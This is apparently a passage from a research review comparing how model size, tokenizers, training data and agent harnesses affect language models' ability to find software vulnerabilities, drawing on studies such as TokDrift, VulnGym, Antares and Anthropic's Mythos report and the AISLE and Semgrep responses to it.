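Dagan and colleagues tested how a different tokenizer would have affected Code Llama. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 billion tokens of code, as Meta had done to make Code Llama, but with new tokenizers of 80,000 entries. The version with GPT-4's splitting rules solved 30.8% of one set of Python problems on the first attempt, while Code Llama 7B solved 32.1%. On a second set, the retrained model solved 42.6% and Code Llama solved 41.9%.

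In a 1.5B model, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries left the score on the first set between 20.5% and 20.8%, but the score fell to 18.0% when the tokenizer had no splitting rules.

This experiment is the best evidence against the tokenizer explanation, because its tokenizer change is similar to the one from Code Llama to Llama 3. However, it tested writing short Python programs rather than finding vulnerable lines. Its largest model had 7 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a tokenizer effect that appears only at 70B.

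### Names and operators split across tokens

A tokenizer can also split the same name differently depending on how a programmer writes it. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) tested whether these differences affect a model's answers. They changed the spacing or naming style in Java and Python programs without changing what the programs did, and asked nine models to fix bugs, summarise code or translate it into the other language.

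The table shows how often an answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after a change in spacing.

| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 10.2% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | 7.1% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B, 6.7B, 33B) | 8.4% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to changes in token boundaries, so these boundaries can matter less as models grow. In the worst case, adding spaces around operators in Java lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.2% to 34.9%, while the 70B model lost 0.4 points. The differences between sizes were not statistically significant for changes in naming style.

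This pattern is a weak explanation for the line-level puzzle. It also appears in DeepSeek-Coder, whose tokenizer has about the same vocabulary size as Code Llama's and produces code sequences of the same average length. Code Llama was not in the experiment, but there is no obvious reason it would be an exception. Llama 3 was the most sensitive family overall, so its new tokenizer doesn't seem to have made it unusually robust.

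The spacing changes also made the code look unusual. In Java code on GitHub, `()` is about 700 times as common as `( )`. Some answers may therefore have changed because of the unfamiliar formatting rather than the token boundaries.

The choice between subwords and whole words has a larger effect. *Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that subwords improved repair accuracy by 15.69% on average. A whole-word vocabulary has no entry for a name such as `set_score` unless that name was in the text used to build it. This choice can't explain a difference between Code Llama and Llama 3, because both use subwords.

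### What the two families trained on

Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code, but trained Llama 3 from scratch. The table uses Meta's published figures, in trillions of tokens. The last two rows are rough estimates that assume code is 85% of Code Llama's extra training data and 17% of Llama 3's training data. They leave out the small amount of code in Llama 2's data.

| | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
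|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Extra training, mostly on code | 0.5 | 1 | none | none |
| Code seen | 0.4 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 360 | 43 | 1,900 | 210 |

Although Llama 3 is a general model, it was trained on three to six times as many tokens of code as Code Llama. The difference in the amount of code is probably larger, since each Llama 3 token covers more code on average. Training data is therefore a more plausible reason than the tokenizer for Llama 3 70B's strong line-level score.

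Code Llama's decline is harder to explain this way. The 70B model had twice as much extra training as the 7B model, so it saw more code and still did worse. It had far fewer training tokens per parameter, but its 43 is still about twice the common rule of thumb of 20 for using training compute efficiently. A shortage of data might have reduced the gain from size, but it shouldn't have turned it into a loss.

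A mismatched prompt layout is one possible cause, unrelated to tokenizers or training data. Meta's instruct version of Code Llama 70B expects a different layout from the smaller versions. If Shu and colleagues used the instruct versions with the same layout for both sizes, the 70B model may have had trouble following the task. Tuning could then have taught it the layout, which would fit its improvement afterward. Running the untuned 70B model with each layout would be a simple test of this idea.

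### Code-specialised and general models

Code Llama and Llama 2 share a tokenizer and their general pretraining, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of extra code training. In Lin and Mohaisen's Java test, Code Llama was more accurate than Llama 2 at 7B but less accurate at 70B. Code Llama 70B's smaller context window could explain the reversal, so the result isn't good evidence that code training harms large models.

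*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) compared five pairs of code-specialised and general models on a balanced sample of the BigVul dataset. With prompts alone, Code Llama had an F1 of 76% and CodeGemma 79%, while Llama 3.1 and Mistral scored between 60% and 64%, below the 67% that would come from flagging every function as vulnerable. After tuning, a general 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the highest F1, at 93%.

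These scores probably overstate what the models can detect. The prompts included the type of vulnerability and a description of it, which may have revealed the answer. The tuning data included commit messages, in which developers often say that a change fixes a security flaw.

Most of the pairs also differ in more than code training. Mistral has 7 billion parameters, while its code-specialised partner, Codestral, has 22 billion. Llama 3.1 8B is a year newer than Code Llama 7B and has a different tokenizer. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B are a much better match because they have the same size and tokenizer. Sultana and colleagues conclude that code-specialised models did better with prompts on complex tasks, but general models were nearly as effective.

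The evidence that code specialisation helps is therefore mixed. A general model may also have been trained on more code than an older specialised one, as Llama 3 was.

### Architecture and active parameters

Comparisons across families are even harder when the models also differ in architecture. Researchers can measure the size of a mixture-of-experts model by its total or its active parameters, but the two counts are the same in a dense model.

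*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) repeated an earlier test of GPT-4 and extended it to other architectures. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Each model had to identify which of nine types of vulnerability were present in 142 vulnerable contracts. Every model received the same prompts and ran five times.

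The table combines the answers for all nine types. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, for which guessing scores zero.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not public | not public | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35B | 3B | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 12B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
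| RWKV-7 | 14B | 14B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 2.4B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Neither active nor total parameter count predicts the ranking. Qwen3.5 did far better than DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although both are mixture-of-experts models with similar numbers of active parameters. It also beat Gemma 3, which has four times as many active parameters. Qwen3.5 has the most total parameters of the four open models, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the second most and came last.

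Architecture doesn't explain the ranking either, since the two mixture-of-experts models rank apart. They come from different companies, were released about two years apart, and have different training data and tokenizers. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

Iuliano and colleagues acknowledge that their study design doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, yet elsewhere they call detection behaviour "highly sensitive to architectural choices". They attribute RWKV-7's low recall mainly to its architecture, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to each earlier token. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since a flaw in a contract can depend on code far apart in the file, but RWKV-7 also differs from the other models in training data and tuning. One way to check would be to test it on shorter contracts, where the fixed-size memory should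 matter less.

Some of the variation may come from the benchmark. The contracts have been public for years, so some models may have trained on them. The averages over the nine types, which Iuliano and colleagues discuss most, depend heavily on rare types. The recall figures for one type are consistent with its having only one vulnerable contract, yet that type counts for a ninth of each average. Without it, GPT-4's lead over Qwen3.5 on this measure falls from 0.12 to about 0.06.

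### An experiment that would isolate the tokenizer

Extra parameters didn't help Code Llama and Llama 3 equally. Comparing only two families isn't enough to explain why, because any difference between them could be the cause. An explanation of the line-level results would have to account for how differently the two families' F1 changed with size. For the untuned models, those changes differed by 0.34 with examples in the prompt and by about 0.10 without them.

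A direct test would start with Llama 2 at 7B and 70B and make two copies of each, one with the original tokenizer and one with Llama 3's. Researchers would then train all four models on the same code and give them the same line-level test. If the 70B model's lead over the 7B model were much larger with the new tokenizer than with the old one, the tokenizer would explain at least part of the puzzle.

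The further training would need to be long enough for the models to adapt to the new tokenizer, which Dagan and colleagues found took about 50 billion tokens for a 1.5B model. At that length, the four runs would take very roughly 100,000 processor-hours on the A800s that Shu and colleagues used, mostly for the 70B models. The researchers would also have to choose between training on equal amounts of text and equal numbers of tokens, because the new tokenizer fits more code into each token. Dagan and colleagues report results for both.

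Testing the effect of code training would take much less compute. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder share a tokenizer and are both available at 7B and 32B, so researchers could run the line-level test on all four models without further training. If the 32B model's lead over the 7B model were larger in the Coder family, the extra code training would be a likely reason.

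## Searching whole repositories and the dispute over small models

Most of the tests so far gave the model a function or a file to judge. A security team looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know where to look, and there may be a lot of code to search. The kernel of the FreeBSD operating system, for example, has about 35,000 files. To search that much code, a team can run the model as an agent, which uses tools to list files, search for words and open code, and selects what to read next at each step. The software that supplies the tools and manages the steps is called the agent's harness.

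Model size could matter more for searching whole repositories than for checking single functions, where even the largest gains from size were modest.

### How small deficits compound

Suppose `set_score` is in one file of a game server, and code in another file reads the value of `i` from a network message. An agent has to choose the right files, notice that the check lets negative numbers through, and trace `i` back to the message through each call. It also has to confirm that no function along the way rejects negative numbers. A mistake at any step can make the agent miss the flaw or raise a false alarm.

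If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all of them right is the chance of getting one right raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success at each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 4% |

If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 80%, a test of a single step would show a fairly small gap. But the better model is almost three times as likely to get nine steps in a row right. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the effect is usually weaker than this.

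False alarms also increase with the number of files searched. An agent that wrongly flags 1% of clean files would raise about 350 false alarms in the FreeBSD kernel.

### Four sizes of Qwen3.5 on known flaws

*VulnGym* contains 184 security advisories from 23 popular open-source projects. For each flaw, it records the entry point where outside data comes in, the critical operation where the flaw takes effect, and the path between them. An agent counts as finding a flaw if it locates both ends of at least one path to within five lines. The agent is given the advisory's title and description, which makes the task easier than searching for unknown flaws.

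The researchers sorted the flaws by path length, counting up to seven steps as easy, eight as medium and nine or more as hard. They ran Qwen3.5 at 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B in the same harness, Claude Code. The 2B and 4B models found only easy flaws. The 9B model found 7 of 110 easy flaws, 1 of 31 medium ones and no hard ones. The 27B model scored best at every level and found 4 of the 31 hard flaws.

Compounding would produce this pattern, but the counts are small. If two models were equally good, a split of four to zero would happen about one time in eight. The 27B model's lead at all three levels makes its advantage more believable. The 4B model beat the 9B model on easy flaws, but the 9B model found only seven of them, so that reversal may depend on a few cases.

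The researchers also tried three larger models on the hard flaws, each in three harnesses. The table gives the number found out of 31.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as Qwen3.5 27B, but found the same number of flaws in the same harness. The larger models beat the 27B model's result only in other harnesses, in which the 27B model was not tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found more than twice as many flaws in OpenHands as in Claude Code.

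The three larger models failed at several points. In 27% of their failures, the agent named neither of the right files. In another 30%, it reached at least one right file but neither of the right lines, and in 23% it found the critical operation but not the entry point. When the steps were tested separately, the highest success rate was 30% for finding the critical operation given the entry point, and 19% for finding the entry point given the critical operation. These rates are far below any in the compounding table, though the five-line rule may reject some reasonable answers.

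### Local agents and newer generations

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues tested agents built on models that fit on a single graphics processor. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that triggered the flaw. Reproducing a flaw differs from detecting one, but it includes finding the flaw in the code.

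They ran each of twelve model configurations three times on ten tasks. Most configurations solved the six easier tasks most of the time, so their results differed mainly on the four harder ones. The table lists the main configurations and their typical number of tool calls per run on the harder tasks.

| Model | Easier tasks, of 18 runs | Harder tasks, of 12 runs | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
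| Qwen3.5 4B | 14 | 0 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12 | 0 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 72 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 13 | 1 | 115 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17 | 4 | 166 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (3B active) | 17 | 4 | 185 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 17 | 4 | 203 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | 13 | 8 | 179 |

García-Carrasco and colleagues describe size as a threshold because neither model below 27B solved any of the harder tasks. Within Qwen3.5, the 27B model succeeded in one of 12 runs on those tasks, and the two smaller models in none of 24. Including two lower-precision versions of the 27B model raises its total to 4 of 36. If all these models were equally able, the smaller ones would still fail all 24 runs about 12% of the time.

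Model generation made a clearer difference. On the harder tasks, Qwen3.5 27B succeeded in 4 of 36 runs and Qwen3.8 27B in 12 of 24, counting runs at every precision. The newer models also worked longer. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained them to reason for longer, which could explain some of the gain.

Speed affected the results too. Seven of the twelve runs of Qwen3.8 at full precision hit the two-hour limit on the harder tasks. The 8-bit version generates text almost twice as fast and solved four more, two of which would have exceeded the limit at the slower speed. A larger model is usually slower on the same hardware, so a time limit can hide some of its ability.

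In nearly every run the researchers examined, the model identified the vulnerable function and the right cause, even when the run failed. Models had more trouble turning that diagnosis into a working input. The study is therefore weak evidence that small models are worse at recognising a flaw, at least when they have a description of it.

### A trained 3B model close to GPT-5.5

Training a small model to search repositories can make up for a large difference in size. For *Antares* (2026), Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues trained models with 350M, 1B and 3B parameters to locate vulnerable files. They work at Cisco, which sells security products.

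The models first learned from written examples of security reasoning and of searches through code. They then practised on repositories with known flaws, where reinforcement learning rewarded them for naming the right files.

The test has 500 tasks from 290 repositories that Vijay and colleagues kept out of the training data. An agent receives only a description of a CWE type, such as "out-of-bounds write", and can run up to 15 commands before naming the files it suspects. The score is the average F1 for those files across all tasks. Of the models in this table, only the Antares models had the special training.

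| Model | Active parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | not public | 0.229 |
| Antares 3B | 3B | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | not public | 0.221 |
| Antares 1B | 1B | 0.209 |
| Antares 350M | 0.35B | 0.135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 10B | 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3B | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.6B | 0.070 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.1B | 0.069 |
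| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 0.043 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4B | 0.034 |

With 500 tasks, the sampling error on an F1 near 0.22 is at most about ±0.036, so Antares 3B and GPT-5.5 performed about equally. GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, but running the full test with it cost about $141, compared with less than $1 for Antares 3B.

Among the untrained models, size helped up to a point. Qwen3.5's score doubled from 9B to 27B, and Gemma 4's tripled from 4B to 31B. Both gains are larger than sampling error. Qwen3.5's score didn't rise further from 27B to 122B, perhaps because the 122B model uses only 10 billion parameters for each token. But the number of active parameters doesn't fully explain the scores, since the 35B model uses only 3 billion and scored about the same as the 27B one.

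The Antares models plateaued similarly. F1 rose by 0.074 from 350M to 1B, but by only 0.014 from 1B to 3B. The 3B model still gave shorter and more accurate answers than the 350M model, naming an average of 1.8 files per task versus 4.2, with a precision of 0.30 versus 0.14.

The small trained models had the greatest advantage when there was little code to search. On the 20 tasks with less than 100 KB of code, both the 1B and 3B models scored above 0.8. On the 223 tasks with more than 10 MB, GPT-5.5 did better than either. All models did much worse when a flaw involved five or more files. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 15 commands to 30 helped only slightly, and its score fell sharply when the limit was 100. Vijay and colleagues think it collected more suspicious code than it could sort through.

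Every repository in the test contains a flaw of the stated type, so an agent gains nothing by reporting that the code is clean. The benchmark has a second part with patched code, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. Antares 3B might raise many false alarms on code with no such flaw, which is most of the code a scanner checks.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

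They first had a Claude model rank each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started many agents on different files, beginning with the highest ranked, and asked each to find a vulnerability. An agent could read the code and run the program to test a suspicion. Finally, another copy of Mythos judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important.

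About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Carlini and colleagues give some evidence that the model is accurate, since outside experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Most of the flaws were memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm while the program runs. This makes the last step of the search much more reliable than for other kinds of flaw.

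They also ran earlier models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to its models and, according to its *Claude Security* product page, a service that scans code and suggests fixes.

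### AISLE's test on isolated code

Within two days, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do much of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave eight models the functions that contained two of Anthropic's showcased flaws. AISLE sells a scanning system that uses models from several developers, so it benefits if buyers believe that the system matters more than the model.

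One flaw was in a FreeBSD function that copied data from a network message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. All eight models found it. They included GPT-OSS 20B, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, but also DeepSeek-R1, which is very large.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS 120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained it fully. Kimi K2, a large open model, explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

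The prompts made both tasks easier. For FreeBSD, Fort told the models that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length. For OpenBSD, the prompt suggested that the models consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on what the models would find in an unaided search.

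After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS 20B also flagged the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions. All six found the flaw every time. On the repaired version, GPT-OSS 120B was right all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS 20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were wrong every time. GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest model and the one that had seemed most impressive, therefore gave no sign that it could tell the two versions apart, and would score zero on pairwise accuracy.

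Fort also reports something close to inverse scaling on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS 20B judged it correctly, while many larger models did not. But the inexpensive GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every time, while the cheaper 2.5 Flash failed every time. One program can't establish a trend with size in either direction.

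### Semgrep's test on whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with no description of it. It ran each model eight times, then repeated the test with only the vulnerable function.

The table gives counts from the results of each run. For whole files, it shows how often a model's main finding was in the right function. For single functions, it shows how often the model identified at least part of the flaw.

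| Model | OpenBSD file | OpenBSD function | FreeBSD file | FreeBSD function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in only 3 of 80 runs on whole files, but in 66 of 80 on single functions. Semgrep's text is less favourable to DeepSeek-R1 on the FreeBSD function than its list of runs. Semgrep concludes that the models could not find the flaws without very revealing hints, but this conclusion depends on a strict standard for what counts as a complete explanation. On single functions, its results largely agree with AISLE's. The models' main difficulty was picking out the right function in a whole file.

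Semgrep's test did not include Mythos or any very small model, so it can't show how either would have done under the same conditions. Eight runs are also few compared with Anthropic's thousand, and a model that fails all eight could still succeed in up to about 31% of runs. Because Semgrep did not include the repaired functions, some of the 66 successes may have come from models that would flag almost anything.

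### A scanner that reads every file

AISLE had already published a second experiment before Semgrep's post appeared. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that replaces an agent's choices with a fixed procedure applied to every file:

1. A cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters.
2. The model looks for flaws, with the briefing and some worked examples in its prompt.
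3. The model reviews each finding several times and can search the rest of the repository for evidence.

Fort tested six models on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times before the repair and three times after it. The table compares the results for three of these models with their earlier results on the function alone.

| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: fix recognised | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: fix recognised |
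|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The repeated review seems to have eliminated GPT-OSS 20B's false alarm about the repaired function while causing one missed detection. That is decent evidence that a good procedure can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses. But Fort counted a repaired file as correct if the scanner reported nothing related to this flaw, even if it raised other false alarms in the file.

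The scanner then searched the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 Nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one, and a memory error about 26 years old was still under investigation. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

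This shows that a cheap model can find real, previously unreported bugs without anyone choosing the function. The number of false findings among the hundreds can't be determined from the post, because Fort doesn't say how many of the top 30 to 40 were real bugs and doesn't report checking the rest. Fort also doesn't report that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and says it would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier.

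Fort argues that many cheap searches can beat one expensive one. Repetition helps if a model finds a flaw some of the time. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding it, three independent runs would find it 96% of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms. If each run wrongly flagged a random 2% of the 35,000 files, one run would raise 700 false alarms and three would raise about 2,060. More runs can't help a model that never finds the flaw. In the study of local agents, Qwen3.5 4B processed nearly three times as many tokens per run as the 27B model on the harder tasks and still solved none.

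AISLE later reported several critical flaws in FreeBSD that it said Mythos had missed. AISLE found them with its full commercial system, which uses several models, so the findings are weak evidence of how small a model can be and still detect such flaws.

### Mythos on a different kind of flaw

In August 2026, Semgrep was able to test Mythos itself. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measures how well models find one type of flaw that lets users reach other people's records by changing an identifier. The test covers four codebases with 144 known examples.

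Mythos found 20 of them (13.9% recall), and 80% of its reports were correct. GLM-5.2 found 16.0%, and Claude Opus 5, the best model in a standard set-up, found 38.2%. By Semgrep's count, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 on recall.

The comparison was unequal. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also scored Mythos's findings with a language model but used fixed matching rules for the others. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat success at finding memory errors as a measure of general security ability.

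Semgrep also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and the model's recall varied by a factor of 6.5, more than the gap between the best and worst models in a standard set-up. One of the harnesses was Semgrep's own product, so the company has an interest in showing that the harness matters.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The dispute was also about how soon everyone would have access to abilities like Mythos's. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while developers control access to closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the gap between the two kinds of model in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks.

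The best open-weight model in that test was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It roughly matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the long ones. AISI therefore put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models. But it notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, which open models had yet to match.

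*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a gap of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI uses its own index of security ability, so the difference from AISI's estimate doesn't mean that the gap grew. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

Both measurements cover more than detection, and neither compares small models with large ones. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as models that run easily on a laptop. It could trail a closed model because it has fewer parameters, or because its developer had less computing power, different data or less time.

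### Why frontier gains are not evidence about size

Mythos caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's comparison, but it is unclear whether model size explains the difference because Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count. Price is a poor proxy for size, since it also reflects demand and the developer's strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol cost the most to run of the three GPT-5.6 models in Semgrep's August test and had the lowest recall.

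Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. More parameters may have contributed to all three improvements, but so may better data, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning before each step.

Those other factors can greatly improve open models' results without any increase in size. Antares 3B started from a model that scored close to zero, and training alone brought it level with GPT-5.5. The 27B Qwen models improved over three generations without growing, while their number of tool calls more than doubled. Changing the harness alone raised the number of hard flaws DeepSeek-V4-Flash found from three to seven. A new closed model may differ from its predecessor in training, reasoning time and tools all at once, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size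 from the effects of these changes.
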